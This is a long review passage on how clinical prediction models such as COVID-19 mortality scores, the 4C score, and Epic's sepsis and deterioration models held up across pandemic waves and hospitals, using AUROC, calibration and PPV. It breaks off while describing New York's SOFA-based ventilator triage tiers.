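In Massachusetts, the death rate among COVID-19 inpatients halved within months. In *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* (2021), Castro, McCoy and Perlis tested two regression models that they had fitted to first-wave patients, using personal details, chronic illnesses and laboratory results. One model predicts death in hospital, and the other predicts severe illness, defined as intensive care, use of a ventilator or death. They ran both on 2,892 adults admitted to the same six hospitals between June 2020 and January 2021, which included a quiet summer and the second wave. They kept the threshold that had identified the riskiest fifth of patients in the original data.

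| | First wave | Later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 11.1% | 5.8% |
| Went on a ventilator | 6.9% | 2.4% |
| AUROC for death | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| PPV for death | 46% | 22% |
| AUROC for severe illness | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| PPV for severe illness | 55% | 25% |

The lower death rate is enough to explain the drop in PPV. Castro and colleagues report academic and community hospitals separately. Combined, their results give a sensitivity for death of about 63% in the first wave and 66% later, with a specificity of about 85% both times. At the later death rate of 5.8%, the first-wave sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 20%, close to the 22% observed. The same calculation for the first wave gives a PPV of about 39%, compared with the reported 46%, so the true fall was probably smaller than reported, though still large.

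It is less clear why fewer patients died. The later patients were a year older on average and had slightly more chronic illness, so they were not at lower risk by those measures. Treatment may have improved, or the hospitals may have admitted people with milder infections. Ventilator use fell by about two thirds and deaths by about half, which may mean that doctors had also become slower to ventilate. That would lower the rate of "severe illness" even if patients were just as ill.

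The model for predicting death performed worse in younger patients than its overall AUROC of 0.83 suggests. Of the 698 later patients under 50, seven died, and the model flagged none of them. Its AUROC in this group was 0.56, little better than chance, although with so few deaths the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.31 to 0.80. The severe illness model did only slightly better, flagging about 3 of the 17 patients under 50 who became severely ill. Among patients aged 50 to 69, the AUROC for death fell from 0.83 to 0.70, and among those aged 70 and over it rose from 0.76 to 0.81. The overall AUROC can stay high because it includes every pairing of an old patient who died with a young one who survived, and age alone ranks most of those pairs correctly. The model would be much less useful to a doctor choosing between two 45-year-olds.

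In *Training and testing of a gradient boosted machine learning model*, Fuller, Hasan and colleagues (2023) trained a model made of small decision trees on 282,051 patients with suspected COVID-19 at seven emergency departments in the Western Cape, South Africa. These patients came during the Alpha, Beta and Delta waves, and 4.0% of them died or needed intensive care or breathing support within 30 days. The researchers then ran the model on 130,407 patients who came between November 2021 and March 2022, after the Omicron variant emerged, and 1.98% of them had one of these outcomes. The paper also mentions a rate of 35.7%, but that comes from a separate test in two Sudanese hospitals and doesn't measure change over time in the Western Cape.

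The AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.84, and the average predicted risk was 1.7 times the observed rate. The model must therefore have predicted an average risk of about 3.4%, somewhat below the 4.0% of the earlier waves, so the Omicron patients had milder readings. But most of the fall in bad outcomes came from a lower risk at the same readings, which is a concept shift. Vaccination, immunity from earlier infection and a less dangerous variant could all have contributed, and the model had no input for any of them.

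The starting AUROC of 0.91 may overstate how well the model predicted bad outcomes. Its most important input was the patient's need for oxygen, and the study's table of patients lists intubation (a breathing tube) as one level of that variable. Intubation in the emergency department also counted as a bad outcome. If the model received the variable in this form, one of its inputs already included part of the outcome it was predicting, and its AUROC would drop in any wave where intubations made up a smaller share of the bad outcomes.

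A score for COVID-19 inpatients that staff can recompute daily also ranked patients well but was poorly calibrated. In *Predicting Need for Escalation of Care or Death*, its concordance (equivalent to the AUROC) was 0.91 for next-day escalation to intensive care in the second wave, but its calibration slope was 0.68 and it overestimated the risk. NEWS2, which had not been fitted to COVID-19 patients, had a concordance of 0.89 on the same task.

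### When the rest of the hospital changes

Surges also affect models unrelated to the epidemic disease, such as the Southampton model that predicts hospital admission. Duckworth and colleagues trained it on 40,309 emergency visits from April 2019 onwards, then tested it on 37,367 later visits before the pandemic and 4,726 during it. To find out what had changed, they used SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the model's inputs. If the average patient has a 30% chance of admission and the model gives one patient 55%, SHAP might divide the 25-point difference into +15 for arrival by ambulance, +12 for age and −2 for a normal pulse. The researchers tracked each input's share of the total from week to week.

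Breathing rate and mode of arrival became more important to the model's predictions when the COVID-19 pandemic began, as nurses recorded vital signs more often and fewer people walked in with wounds and other injuries. The patient's main complaint became less important because the hospital's software at first had no category for COVID-19, so staff entered vague ones such as "unwell adult" and put specific signs, such as very low oxygen, in a different field. Even after the hospital added a COVID-19 category, the model could only treat it as missing information because it was not in the training data.

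In the first weeks of March 2020, the patients had visibly changed, but the weekly AUROC had not yet moved outside its margin of error. Breathing rate had also become more important to the model's predictions in December 2019, probably because of influenza, and the model stayed accurate through that winter. A change in SHAP values therefore shows that a model is relying on different inputs, which may or may not make its predictions worse. Duckworth and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot formally detect concept shift.

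Average precision rose only because the hospital was admitting a larger share of its patients. With the threshold set to catch 75% of admissions in each period, the model wrongly flagged a larger share of the patients who went home during the pandemic than of those who went home earlier.

Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, trained a decision-tree model and a neural network on pre-pandemic patients at a Munich hospital, then tested both on patients from four later periods. The models predicted death after non-cardiac surgery using only information available before the operation. Deaths stayed about equally common across the periods, so precision is easier to compare. The precision-recall area in the table is much like average precision.

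| | Before pandemic | First wave | After first wave | Second wave | After second wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 107,468 | 2,251 | 6,504 | 12,112 | 8,042 |
| Deaths | 883 | 22 | 61 | 125 | 65 |
| Emergency admissions | 18.0% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 19.1% | 19.2% |
| AUROC, trees | 0.951 | 0.914 | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| AUROC, neural network | 0.942 | 0.914 | 0.907 | 0.958 | 0.899 |
| Precision-recall area, trees | 0.144 | 0.074 | 0.150 | 0.177 | 0.118 |

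The hospital postponed planned operations in the first wave, so the remaining surgical patients were older and sicker. Both models performed worse, and the tree model's performance then largely recovered as the usual patients came back. The neural network's performance was more erratic.

The dip is uncertain because the first wave included only 22 deaths. The confidence interval for the tree model's first-wave AUROC, 0.871 to 0.957, includes the pre-pandemic value. The interval that Andonov and colleagues give for the precision-recall area, 0.064 to 0.086, looks much too narrow for so few deaths. The pre-pandemic results also make the model look better because they come from a random sample of the same years as the training data, so they include no ordinary drift. The best evidence of a real change is the false alarm rate, which is calculated from more than 2,000 survivors. It rose from 7.3%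 to 10.6%, then returned to between 6% and 8%.

Some changes in record-keeping outlasted the wave. Before the pandemic, 29% of patients had no recorded ASA grade, an anaesthetist's rating of how ill a patient is. This share fell to 20% in the first wave and 15% by the end of the study. The median number of consultations before surgery, one of the tree model's three most important inputs, rose from two to three and stayed there. The model's performance recovered despite these lasting changes, so the temporary change in patients is a more likely cause of the dip.

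### More records, more alerts

At another German hospital, however, changes in records seem to have produced more alerts without any surge in illness. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) built models for delirium (sudden confusion), sepsis and acute kidney injury at a community hospital and at a specialist heart and diabetes centre. They trained the models on data up to 2017 or 2018 and tested them on each later year to 2021. No model's AUROC changed significantly between years at either hospital, and the researchers conclude that the pandemic neither worsened performance nor caused a surge of alerts.

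At the community hospital, the sepsis model flagged 11.9% of stays in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, an increase of 45%, although sepsis was equally common in both years, at 1.7% of stays. Even if the model had caught every case, its PPV would have been at most 14% in 2018 and 10% in 2021. Delirium alerts also rose, from 10.8% to 15.4% of stays. The increase began before the pandemic, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think it was probably caused by longer patient records, which contained more observations. However, records also grew longer at the heart centre, where the sepsis alert rate stayed near 13%.

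Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the heart centre, but not for kidney injury at either. To check whether kidney injury only looked stable because it was more common and supplied more data, the researchers reduced the number of patients and, separately, the number of cases. They still found no shift. They suspect the difference comes from how hospitals record each outcome. A fixed rule based on laboratory values defined kidney injury, while sepsis and delirium depended on the diagnosis codes that staff entered at discharge, and the way staff assign codes changes over time.

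To judge whether these changes mattered, the researchers compared the model's net benefit between years. Net benefit credits a model for correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones. It did not differ significantly between years at the thresholds they considered useful. But net benefit applies the same penalty to each false alert however many there are, whereas a ward short of nurses may be unable to answer 45% more alerts. The results are also averaged over whole years, so a few very bad weeks in 2020 might not show up. Several of the researchers work for Dedalus, which supplies hospital software.

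### The 4C Mortality Score from 2020 to 2022

The 4C Mortality Score has a longer record than most COVID-19 scores. British researchers developed it during the first wave, before there was any vaccine or proven drug treatment. It gives up to 7 points for age and fewer for sex, chronic illness, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, consciousness and two blood tests. Totals range from 0 to 21, and 15 or more means a very high risk of dying in hospital.

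The 4C Mortality Score's ability to rank patients by risk has changed little. *External validation of the 4C mortality score among COVID-19 patients* reports an AUROC in Ontario of 0.81 in the first wave, 0.74 in the second and 0.76 in the third. The largest test, *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* (Knight, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), followed 76,588 patients in British hospitals from August 2020 to February 2021 and found an AUROC of 0.78.

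The score also remained well calibrated in Britain, which Knight and colleagues call surprising. Steroids had become standard treatment, and 54% of these patients received them, up from 12% of the patients used to develop the score. The share of patients who died had fallen from 32% to 25%. (The paper's text gives 17.4% instead of 25%, but this omits patients who died after ventilation or intensive care.) Yet patients with a given score died about as often as before, so the overall fall must have come mainly from patients arriving with lower scores. The researchers suggest that two concept shifts may have cancelled out, with steroids lowering the risk of death and the Alpha variant raising it.

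Over the six months as a whole, the odds of death were about 13% higher than the score predicted, an observed-to-expected ratio of about 1.1 at this death rate. But in December 2020 they were about 31% higher, so a patient with a predicted risk of 25% would have faced a risk of about 30%. Deaths among patients over 70 were rising at the time. Knight and colleagues conclude that the score needed no recalibration, which is reasonable for the whole period but less so for hospitals in December.

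By 2022 the error was in the opposite direction. In *Is the 4C Score Still a Valid Item to Predict In-Hospital Mortality*, De Vito, Colpani and colleagues (2023) calculated the score for 1,186 patients at a hospital in Sassari, Italy, between January and July 2022, when Omicron was dominant. 79% of the patients had been vaccinated. The AUROC was again 0.78. They did not publish observed-to-expected ratios, but the death rates that Knight and colleagues found for each risk group can serve as the expected rates.

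| 4C points | Died, Britain 2020–21 | Died, Sassari 2022 | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 1.5% | 0.7% (1 of 137) | 0.49 |
| 4–8 | 9.5% | 4.3% (13 of 302) | 0.45 |
| 9–14 | 32.8% | 13.9% (83 of 596) | 0.42 |
| 15 or more | 63.9% | 41.7% (63 of 151) | 0.65 |

At the British rates, about 323 of the Sassari patients would have died, but 160 did, a ratio of 0.50. Doctors relying on the old percentages would have thought their patients' overall risk of death was twice as high as it was. Halving every prediction would not fully correct this, because it would give the highest-risk group a 32% risk of death when 42% died.

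Early antiviral drugs explain only part of the improvement. The ratio was 0.30 among the 328 patients who received them and 0.56 among the 858 who did not. The comparison is also between hospitals in different countries, Italy and Britain, as well as different periods. *Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality* found that the 4C score was already poorly calibrated in seven Colombian emergency departments in 2020 and 2021, before Omicron, so some of the gap in Sassari may come from location rather than time.

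All these data predate the surge of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) in late 2022 and the 2025–26 influenza season. The studies examine only one influenza season separately, the winter of 2019 in Southampton, which was an ordinary season.

### Admissions, treatment and staff decisions

Only the model stays fixed in these comparisons, and even the meaning of "a COVID-19 patient" can change. *A tale of two waves* reports that 26.7% of COVID-19 inpatients at one Cape Town hospital died in the first wave and 9.9% in the Omicron wave. But 90 of the 121 patients in the Omicron wave did not have COVID-19 pneumonia and had tested positive incidentally. A model tested on all 121 would mostly be predicting the outcome of other illnesses. In Sassari, 22% of the patients had caught the virus in hospital. Castro and colleagues included anyone who tested positive within five days of admission,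 whatever the reason for admission.

Hospitals may also have been using the score while it was being tested. Knight and colleagues note that British guidance used predicted risk to decide who should receive antiviral treatment. If the drugs prevented outcomes that the score had predicted, the score would look less accurate. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* similarly notes that using T-MACS, a model that helps emergency doctors diagnose heart attacks, changes which patients reach later stages of care and how their readings relate to their outcomes. Researchers cannot separate the effect of using a score from a change in the disease with records alone.

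These studies also don't compare the model with the staff it is meant to help, though the Western Cape study is a partial exception. Doctors there admitted 14.7% of patients with suspected COVID-19, and Fuller and colleagues put the risk of wrongly sending a patient home at around 1%. With the model's threshold set at 8%, 13.1% of patients would have been admitted, and 1.3% of those below the threshold would have had a bad outcome. The model did about as well as the doctors, but on the data that suited it best. The study did not test whether doctors would have noticed that the model's predictions had become too high in the Omicron wave, or what they would have done about it.

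## Studies that tested models in other hospitals

Most hospitals use scores that someone else built, which they buy with their records software or copy from a publication. Their patients therefore differ from those in the development data even before an epidemic. In external validation, researchers measure the effect of this difference by running the unchanged model on patients from hospitals that did not supply its development data. These hospitals may have a different mix of patients and may test and treat them differently. A surge can also change all three within a single hospital.

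The researchers first keep the model's original weights and threshold, because adjusting either to the new patients would make the result look better than a hospital could expect. They decide what counts as the outcome and which scores came early enough to count as predictions. They then calculate the AUROC and draw a calibration plot. For the plot, they sort the patients by predicted risk, divide them into groups, and plot each group's average prediction against the share of the group who had the outcome. Points on the diagonal show that predicted risk matches the observed rate, and points below it show that the model overestimates risk.

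Next they count the alerts, the missed cases and the PPV at the threshold staff would use, and repeat the calculations for subgroups such as younger patients. All these checks require enough patients who had the outcome. If a score flags 6 of the 10 patients who die, its sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. If it flags 120 of 200, the interval is 53% to 67%. A small hospital may therefore be most of the way through a surge before it has had enough deaths to evaluate a score developed elsewhere.

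### Testing a model region by region

Developers can also look for differences between places while building a model. *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model for adults hospitalised* (Gupta, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) did this with a model that predicts whether a COVID-19 inpatient will need breathing support or intensive care, or will die. The data covered 74,944 adults with confirmed or strongly suspected COVID-19 in 260 British hospitals between February and August 2020, and 43% of these patients deteriorated.

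Gupta and colleagues divided the hospitals into nine regions and set London aside. They fitted the model to seven of the other eight regions and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each of the eight. This method is called internal-external cross-validation. Performance was similar in all eight regions. However, the model's weights differed slightly from round to round, and the researchers had already used all eight regions to choose its 11 inputs, so none of those regions was entirely new to the model.

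In a stricter test on 8,239 London patients, the final model, fitted to all eight regions, had an AUROC of 0.77 and a calibration slope of 0.96. Its average prediction matched the observed rate, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. London's hospitals belong to the same health service as those in the eight regions, filled in the same research form and treated the same disease in the same months. The test therefore shows that the model worked across Britain in early 2020, but not whether it would work in a hospital abroad or with a later variant.

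### Models from the first months of COVID-19

Few of the other models published in 2020 had nearly this much data. DeCaprio and colleagues built the C-19 index, an early tool for finding people vulnerable to COVID-19, without data from any patients who had the disease. They used American insurance claims from before the pandemic and treated hospital stays for pneumonia, influenza and similar infections as a proxy for severe COVID-19. Testing the index on more claims of the same kind could show only how well it predicted those other illnesses.

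Yan and colleagues used data from 485 COVID-19 patients from the Wuhan area to propose a rule for predicting death from three blood measurements: lactate dehydrogenase (which damaged tissue releases), C-reactive protein (a sign of inflammation) and the number of lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell). They reported more than 90% accuracy, but they fitted the rule to each patient's last blood sample. For patients who died, that sample may have been taken shortly before death, when the outcome is much easier to predict than on admission. Barish and colleagues tested the rule on patients in New York and concluded that it had limited clinical utility.

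Hospitals had hundreds of such models to choose from. Wynants and colleagues kept a running review of them. Its final edition assessed 606 prognostic studies, of which 381 developed new models and 225 tested existing models on new patients. The reviewers judged 29 of the studies to be at low risk of bias and 545 at high risk, most often because of small samples and incomplete evaluation. In the tests on new patients that were at low risk of bias, the AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.78. The 4C Deterioration model was one of the few that performed adequately in these tests.

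Gupta and colleagues describe a test of 22 early prognostic models on the same patients. None was more useful than age alone for predicting death, or oxygen saturation alone for predicting deterioration.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

General-purpose models already in hospitals' software were used on many more patients. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that recomputes each patient's risk every 15 minutes. The model was a logistic regression, and Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

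*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports how the model performed on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, and its calibration was poor. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its PPV was 12%, less than twice the 7% expected from flagging stays at random.

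Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from what each side counted. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign in different ways, and timed its onset by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, argued that the model had therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

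The timing matters because the model used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics at 10:00, the score passes the threshold at 10:15 and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 13:00. A test that counts every score before 13:00 would record almost three hours' warning, even though the doctor had acted first. Of the 2,552 Michigan cases, the model identified only 183 in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics.

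Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. The patients also differed, so the study cannot show how much of the gap each difference explains. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's response that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false positives. A higher threshold would do that, but the model would then miss more than 67% of cases, and its ability to rank patients would stay the same.

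*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments and showed how much the time limit alone can change the result. The model raised an alert in 7,183 of 145,885 visits. In 2,253 of those 7,183 visits, the patient had sepsis at some point, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 31%. Counting only sepsis within a six-hour window lowered the PPV to 7.6% and the sensitivity from about 41% to 15%. The median warning time was zero minutes.

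### Which hospitals got worse results

Another study compared the sepsis model across nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model performed worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, several chronic conditions or cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained each hospital's figures for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56, little better than chance, at the two hospitals where 12% of encounters involved sepsis. It ranged from 0.60 to 0.72 at the other seven, where 4% to 8% did.

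A higher sepsis rate does not by itself lower the AUROC, so the patients without sepsis are the more likely cause. At a hospital that treats many cancers and chronic illnesses, these patients also have fast pulses and abnormal blood tests, which makes it harder for the model to distinguish them from patients with sepsis. The researchers suggest this explanation and think such models may be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less severely ill. With only nine hospitals, they could not separate the effects of sepsis, chronic illness and cancer, which tend to occur together.

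The AUROC could also fall within one hospital when it cancels planned operations and fills the beds with emergencies, as on the invented ward, where it fell from 0.79 to 0.66. The nine-hospital data include the pandemic, but the results are averages over two and a half years, so they don't show whether this happened.

### The second version of the sepsis model

In 2022 Epic replaced the logistic regression with a model made of decision trees, which each health system can refit to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems between 2023 and 2025. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers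 found the score cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, well above the worst results of the nine-hospital study. This again shows how much AUROC depends on the patients and the definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, which used 198,494 encounters, also reports that the new version's results vary with the definition.

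All four health systems had refitted the model before the test, so the study measures how well a locally adjusted model works on the next patients to arrive. It doesn't show how well the model would work in a hospital that installed it without adjusting it. Even the adjusted versions needed different thresholds. A hospital in Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would catch fewer if it used Emory's threshold of 37.

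The table also leaves out patients who met the definition of sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour until the count is available. This removed 30% of the septic patients at Michigan and 10% at Emory. A crowded emergency department that takes longer to draw blood would have more patients whose score comes too late.

Staff saw the alerts during the study, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the definition of sepsis requires both. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the new version went live, so the effect was probably small. They could not run both versions with the alerts hidden from staff because the hospitals depended on them.

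### The Epic Deterioration Index in COVID-19 patients

Epic's Deterioration Index estimates an inpatient's risk of dying or needing more intensive treatment. More than 100 US hospitals had it when COVID-19 arrived, and many used it to support decisions about COVID-19 patients, although its training data included none. In *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Singh and colleagues tested it on 392 COVID-19 admissions at the University of Michigan from March to May 2020. Of these patients, 26% died, went on a ventilator or needed intensive care.

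The AUROC was 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic reports from its own sites. At a threshold of 68.8, the index flagged 14% of patients, and 74% of those deteriorated, typically about a day after their score first reached that level. Sensitivity was 39%, so about 63 of the 103 patients who deteriorated did not reach the threshold beforehand. Singh and colleagues concluded that the index could identify small groups at very high or very low risk but was of limited use as an early warning for all patients.

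In *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021) then compared the index with their own model, PICTURE, at the same hospital. They trained PICTURE on 131,546 encounters from 2014 to 2018 and mostly left out treatments and patterns of missing data because they expected these to change with a new disease. The table shows each model's AUROC, with every updated score counted as a separate prediction.

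| | Patients without COVID-19, 2019 | COVID-19 patients, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters compared | 21,740 | 607 |
| Encounters with deterioration | 4.2% | 20.6% |
| AUROC, PICTURE | 0.819 | 0.849 |
| AUROC, Deterioration Index | 0.763 | 0.803 |

Deterioration was five times as common among the COVID-19 patients as among the others, yet both models ranked patients by risk at least as well in the COVID-19 group. The signs of COVID-19 pneumonia are mostly fast breathing and low oxygen, which deterioration models already weigh heavily. But because deterioration was more common in COVID-19 patients, an alert would be more likely to be correct for them. A score with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 85% would have a PPV of 46% among COVID-19 patients and 13% among the others.

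PICTURE had an advantage over the Deterioration Index because its developers had trained it at the hospital where they tested it. The test was therefore a temporal validation of PICTURE but an external validation of the Deterioration Index. The definition of the outcome also differed between the columns. In 2020 the hospital gave intensive care outside its usual units, so the researchers counted patients who received that level of care wherever their beds were. Otherwise, they would have recorded some correct predictions as false alarms.

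The index performed worse in another group of COVID-19 patients. *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* (Mu et al.) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for deterioration within five days of admission. Another model, M-CURES, scored 0.80 on the same task, so it was possible to rank these patients by risk more accurately. Adding a computer's reading of the chest X-ray raised the index's AUROC only to 0.66.

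### Counting scores or counting patients

The Deterioration Index produces a new score every 15 minutes, and researchers judge these scores in two ways. At the observation level, each score is a separate prediction, which is correct if the patient deteriorates within a set time, such as 12 hours. At the encounter level, each hospital stay counts once, usually by its highest score, and the prediction is correct if the patient deteriorates at any later point in the stay.

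Observation-level and encounter-level analyses weight patients differently. At the observation level, a patient who stays ten days without trouble contributes 960 scores, while one who deteriorates after 12 hours contributes 48. At the encounter level, the two patients count equally, but the first has had 960 chances to produce one misleadingly high score.

*Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the index at the observation and encounter levels, using more than 5 million scores from 13,737 patients in eight Midwestern hospitals. The hospitals ran the index silently from January to May 2021. The AUROC was 0.76 at the observation level and 0.69 at the encounter level, and the index consistently overstated risk at both levels. The study then tested three thresholds at the observation level.

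| Threshold | Sensitivity | PPV | Scores above threshold per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.4 | 50% | 2.1% | 48 |
| 63.9 | 11% | 8.2% | 12 |
| 68.3 | 8% | 10.0% | 10 |

Byrd and colleagues found a PPV of 10% at a threshold of 68.3, while Singh and colleagues found 74% at 68.8. Most of the difference comes from the method and the patients. Singh and colleagues counted each patient once, followed them for the whole stay, and studied a group in which 26% deteriorated. Byrd and colleagues counted every score and looked 12 hours ahead, and only 0.7% of the scores preceded a deterioration in that time. One patient who stays above the threshold for 12 hours produces 48 scores, so 48 scores do not mean 48 bedside visits.

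The observation-level AUROC can also be lower than the patient-level one. For the second version of the sepsis model, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. In late 2022, Epic switched to scoring each observation when evaluating the Deterioration Index because it considered this closer to what clinicians experience. The model's reported AUROC fell from 0.801 to 0.710. A hospital that compared the two figures without knowing the method had changed would conclude that the model had drifted.

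Byrd and colleagues also found that the index's sensitivity at a single threshold differed between groups. Sensitivity in patients under 60 was 0.56 times that in older patients. In American Indian and Alaska Native patients it was 0.64 times that in White patients, though this figure is uncertain because only 33 American Indian or Alaska Native patients deteriorated. The index's AUROC was at least as high in both groups as in their comparison groups. It ranked patients within each group adequately but gave lower scores to those who deteriorated, so a smaller share of them passed the common threshold. In a surge that brings in younger patients, the lower sensitivity among the under-60s would affect many more people.

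### What a pooled result tells a hospital

Patel and colleagues combined seven studies of the Deterioration Index, with 542,983 encounters, and found an AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as Epic's own 0.80. For the first version of the sepsis model they found 0.65, well below Epic's range. An average can hide large differences between studies. For the Deterioration Index, I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, was 97.2%.

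I² is nearly always high when studies are this large, because even small differences between them are larger than chance would explain. The range of results is easier to interpret. Individual results for the Deterioration Index run from 0.63 to 0.85. Among seven hospitals in one Connecticut health system, which used the same software and the same definition of the outcome, they run from 0.72 to 0.85. A hospital cannot know where its own result would fall in that range unless it has tested the index on its own patients.

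The pooled figure also rests on less independent evidence than it seems to. Two of the entries are for COVID-19 patients at the University of Michigan, one covering March to May 2020 (Singh and colleagues) and the other March to September (Cummings and colleagues), so they probably include many of the same people. The analysis omits the eight Midwestern hospitals, where the encounter-level AUROC was 0.69. Few of the studies reported results at a threshold, and the pooled AUROC doesn't measure calibration or show whether using the index prevents deaths.

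### When testing habits differ between hospitals

The comparison of nine hospitals suggests that the sepsis model is less accurate where patients are sicker, but hospitals also differ in what staff measure and how often. In a preprint, *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) tried to separate the effects of these two differences. He trained a series of models on 7,762 patients from one institution to predict death using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Each model added one kind of information to what the previous model used. He then tested the models unchanged on later patients from the same institution and on 43,878 patients from 204 other hospitals.

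| Information the model received | AUROC, same institution | AUROC, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the latest readings | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trends over 48 hours | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus how often and when staff measured | 0.876 | 0.818 |

The performance of all three models fell by about 0.05 or 0.06 when they were tested in other hospitals. Trends in the readings, such as falling blood pressure, improved predictions everywhere. Information about when and how often measurements were taken helped only at the original institution, presumably because doctors in one hospital repeat a blood test when they are worried, while those in another repeat it routinely. When Pike trained models on patients from the many hospitals, this information helped both in hospitals not used for training and at the original institution.

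This may explain why Jeanselme and colleagues found the opposite when they applied models trained on weekday patients to weekend patients, since habits differ much less between weekdays and weekends than between hospitals. In both studies, the pattern's value depends on whether the training data included habits like those in place where the model is later used, but few developers have data from a hospital in crisis.

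Pike also found that deleting the last 12 hours of readings harmed the model that used measurement patterns most, and did more harm than deleting the same number of readings at random. Retraining on similarly thinned records restored the model's advantage, but a hospital would need such records before the staff shortage began. A more basic obstacle was that the databases recorded some variables too differently to match, so Pike had to leave the patient's level of consciousness out of every model, and ventilation out of those he moved to the other hospitals.

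### Machine-learned triage in 2026

Few studies have yet tested newer models on patients arriving at the emergency department. Ashour and El-Banna searched for studies published up to the end of 2025 and report a pooled AUROC of 0.874. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, is 0.803 to 0.922. A hospital should plan with that range in mind, though it is based on only four studies.

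In the four studies that compared a model directly with conventional triage, the model's AUROC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher, so the models consistently ranked patients better. But the studies report calibration so poorly that a hospital can't tell whether, among its own patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% would have the outcome.

Ashour and El-Banna modelled what this advantage would mean for 10,000 emergency visits. They projected that machine-learned triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses but wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more patients, or roughly three or four extra false alarms for each additional illness caught. These projections depend on the assumed threshold and rate of critical illness, and a surge would change that rate within weeks.

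## Studies that applied intensive-care rationing rules to past patients

Under crisis standards of care, a wrong score could lead a hospital to deny a patient a ventilator. American states and hospitals wrote many rationing rules for COVID-19 but rarely activated them, so there are few real decisions to study. Researchers apply the rules to the records of past patients. They calculate each patient's SOFA score, which measures organ failure, at the time when a triage team would have needed it. They then assign the patient to a priority tier and check whether the patient survived. Care was not rationed for these patients, so the records show who died despite intensive care but not who would have died without it.

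### How New York's rule works

Many American crisis standards use the same SOFA tiers as the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015). The New York rule covers every adult who needs a ventilator, whatever the illness. Han and Koch (2020), who both worked for the task force, describe the rule's three steps in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*.

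- Staff exclude patients who have a condition that would kill them almost at once even with aggressive treatment.
- A triage officer or committee sorts the others by SOFA. Patients with 7 points or fewer are "red" and have first claim on a ventilator. Those with 8 to 11 are "yellow" and get one if no red patient needs it. Those with 12 or more are "blue" and receive other treatment or palliative care.
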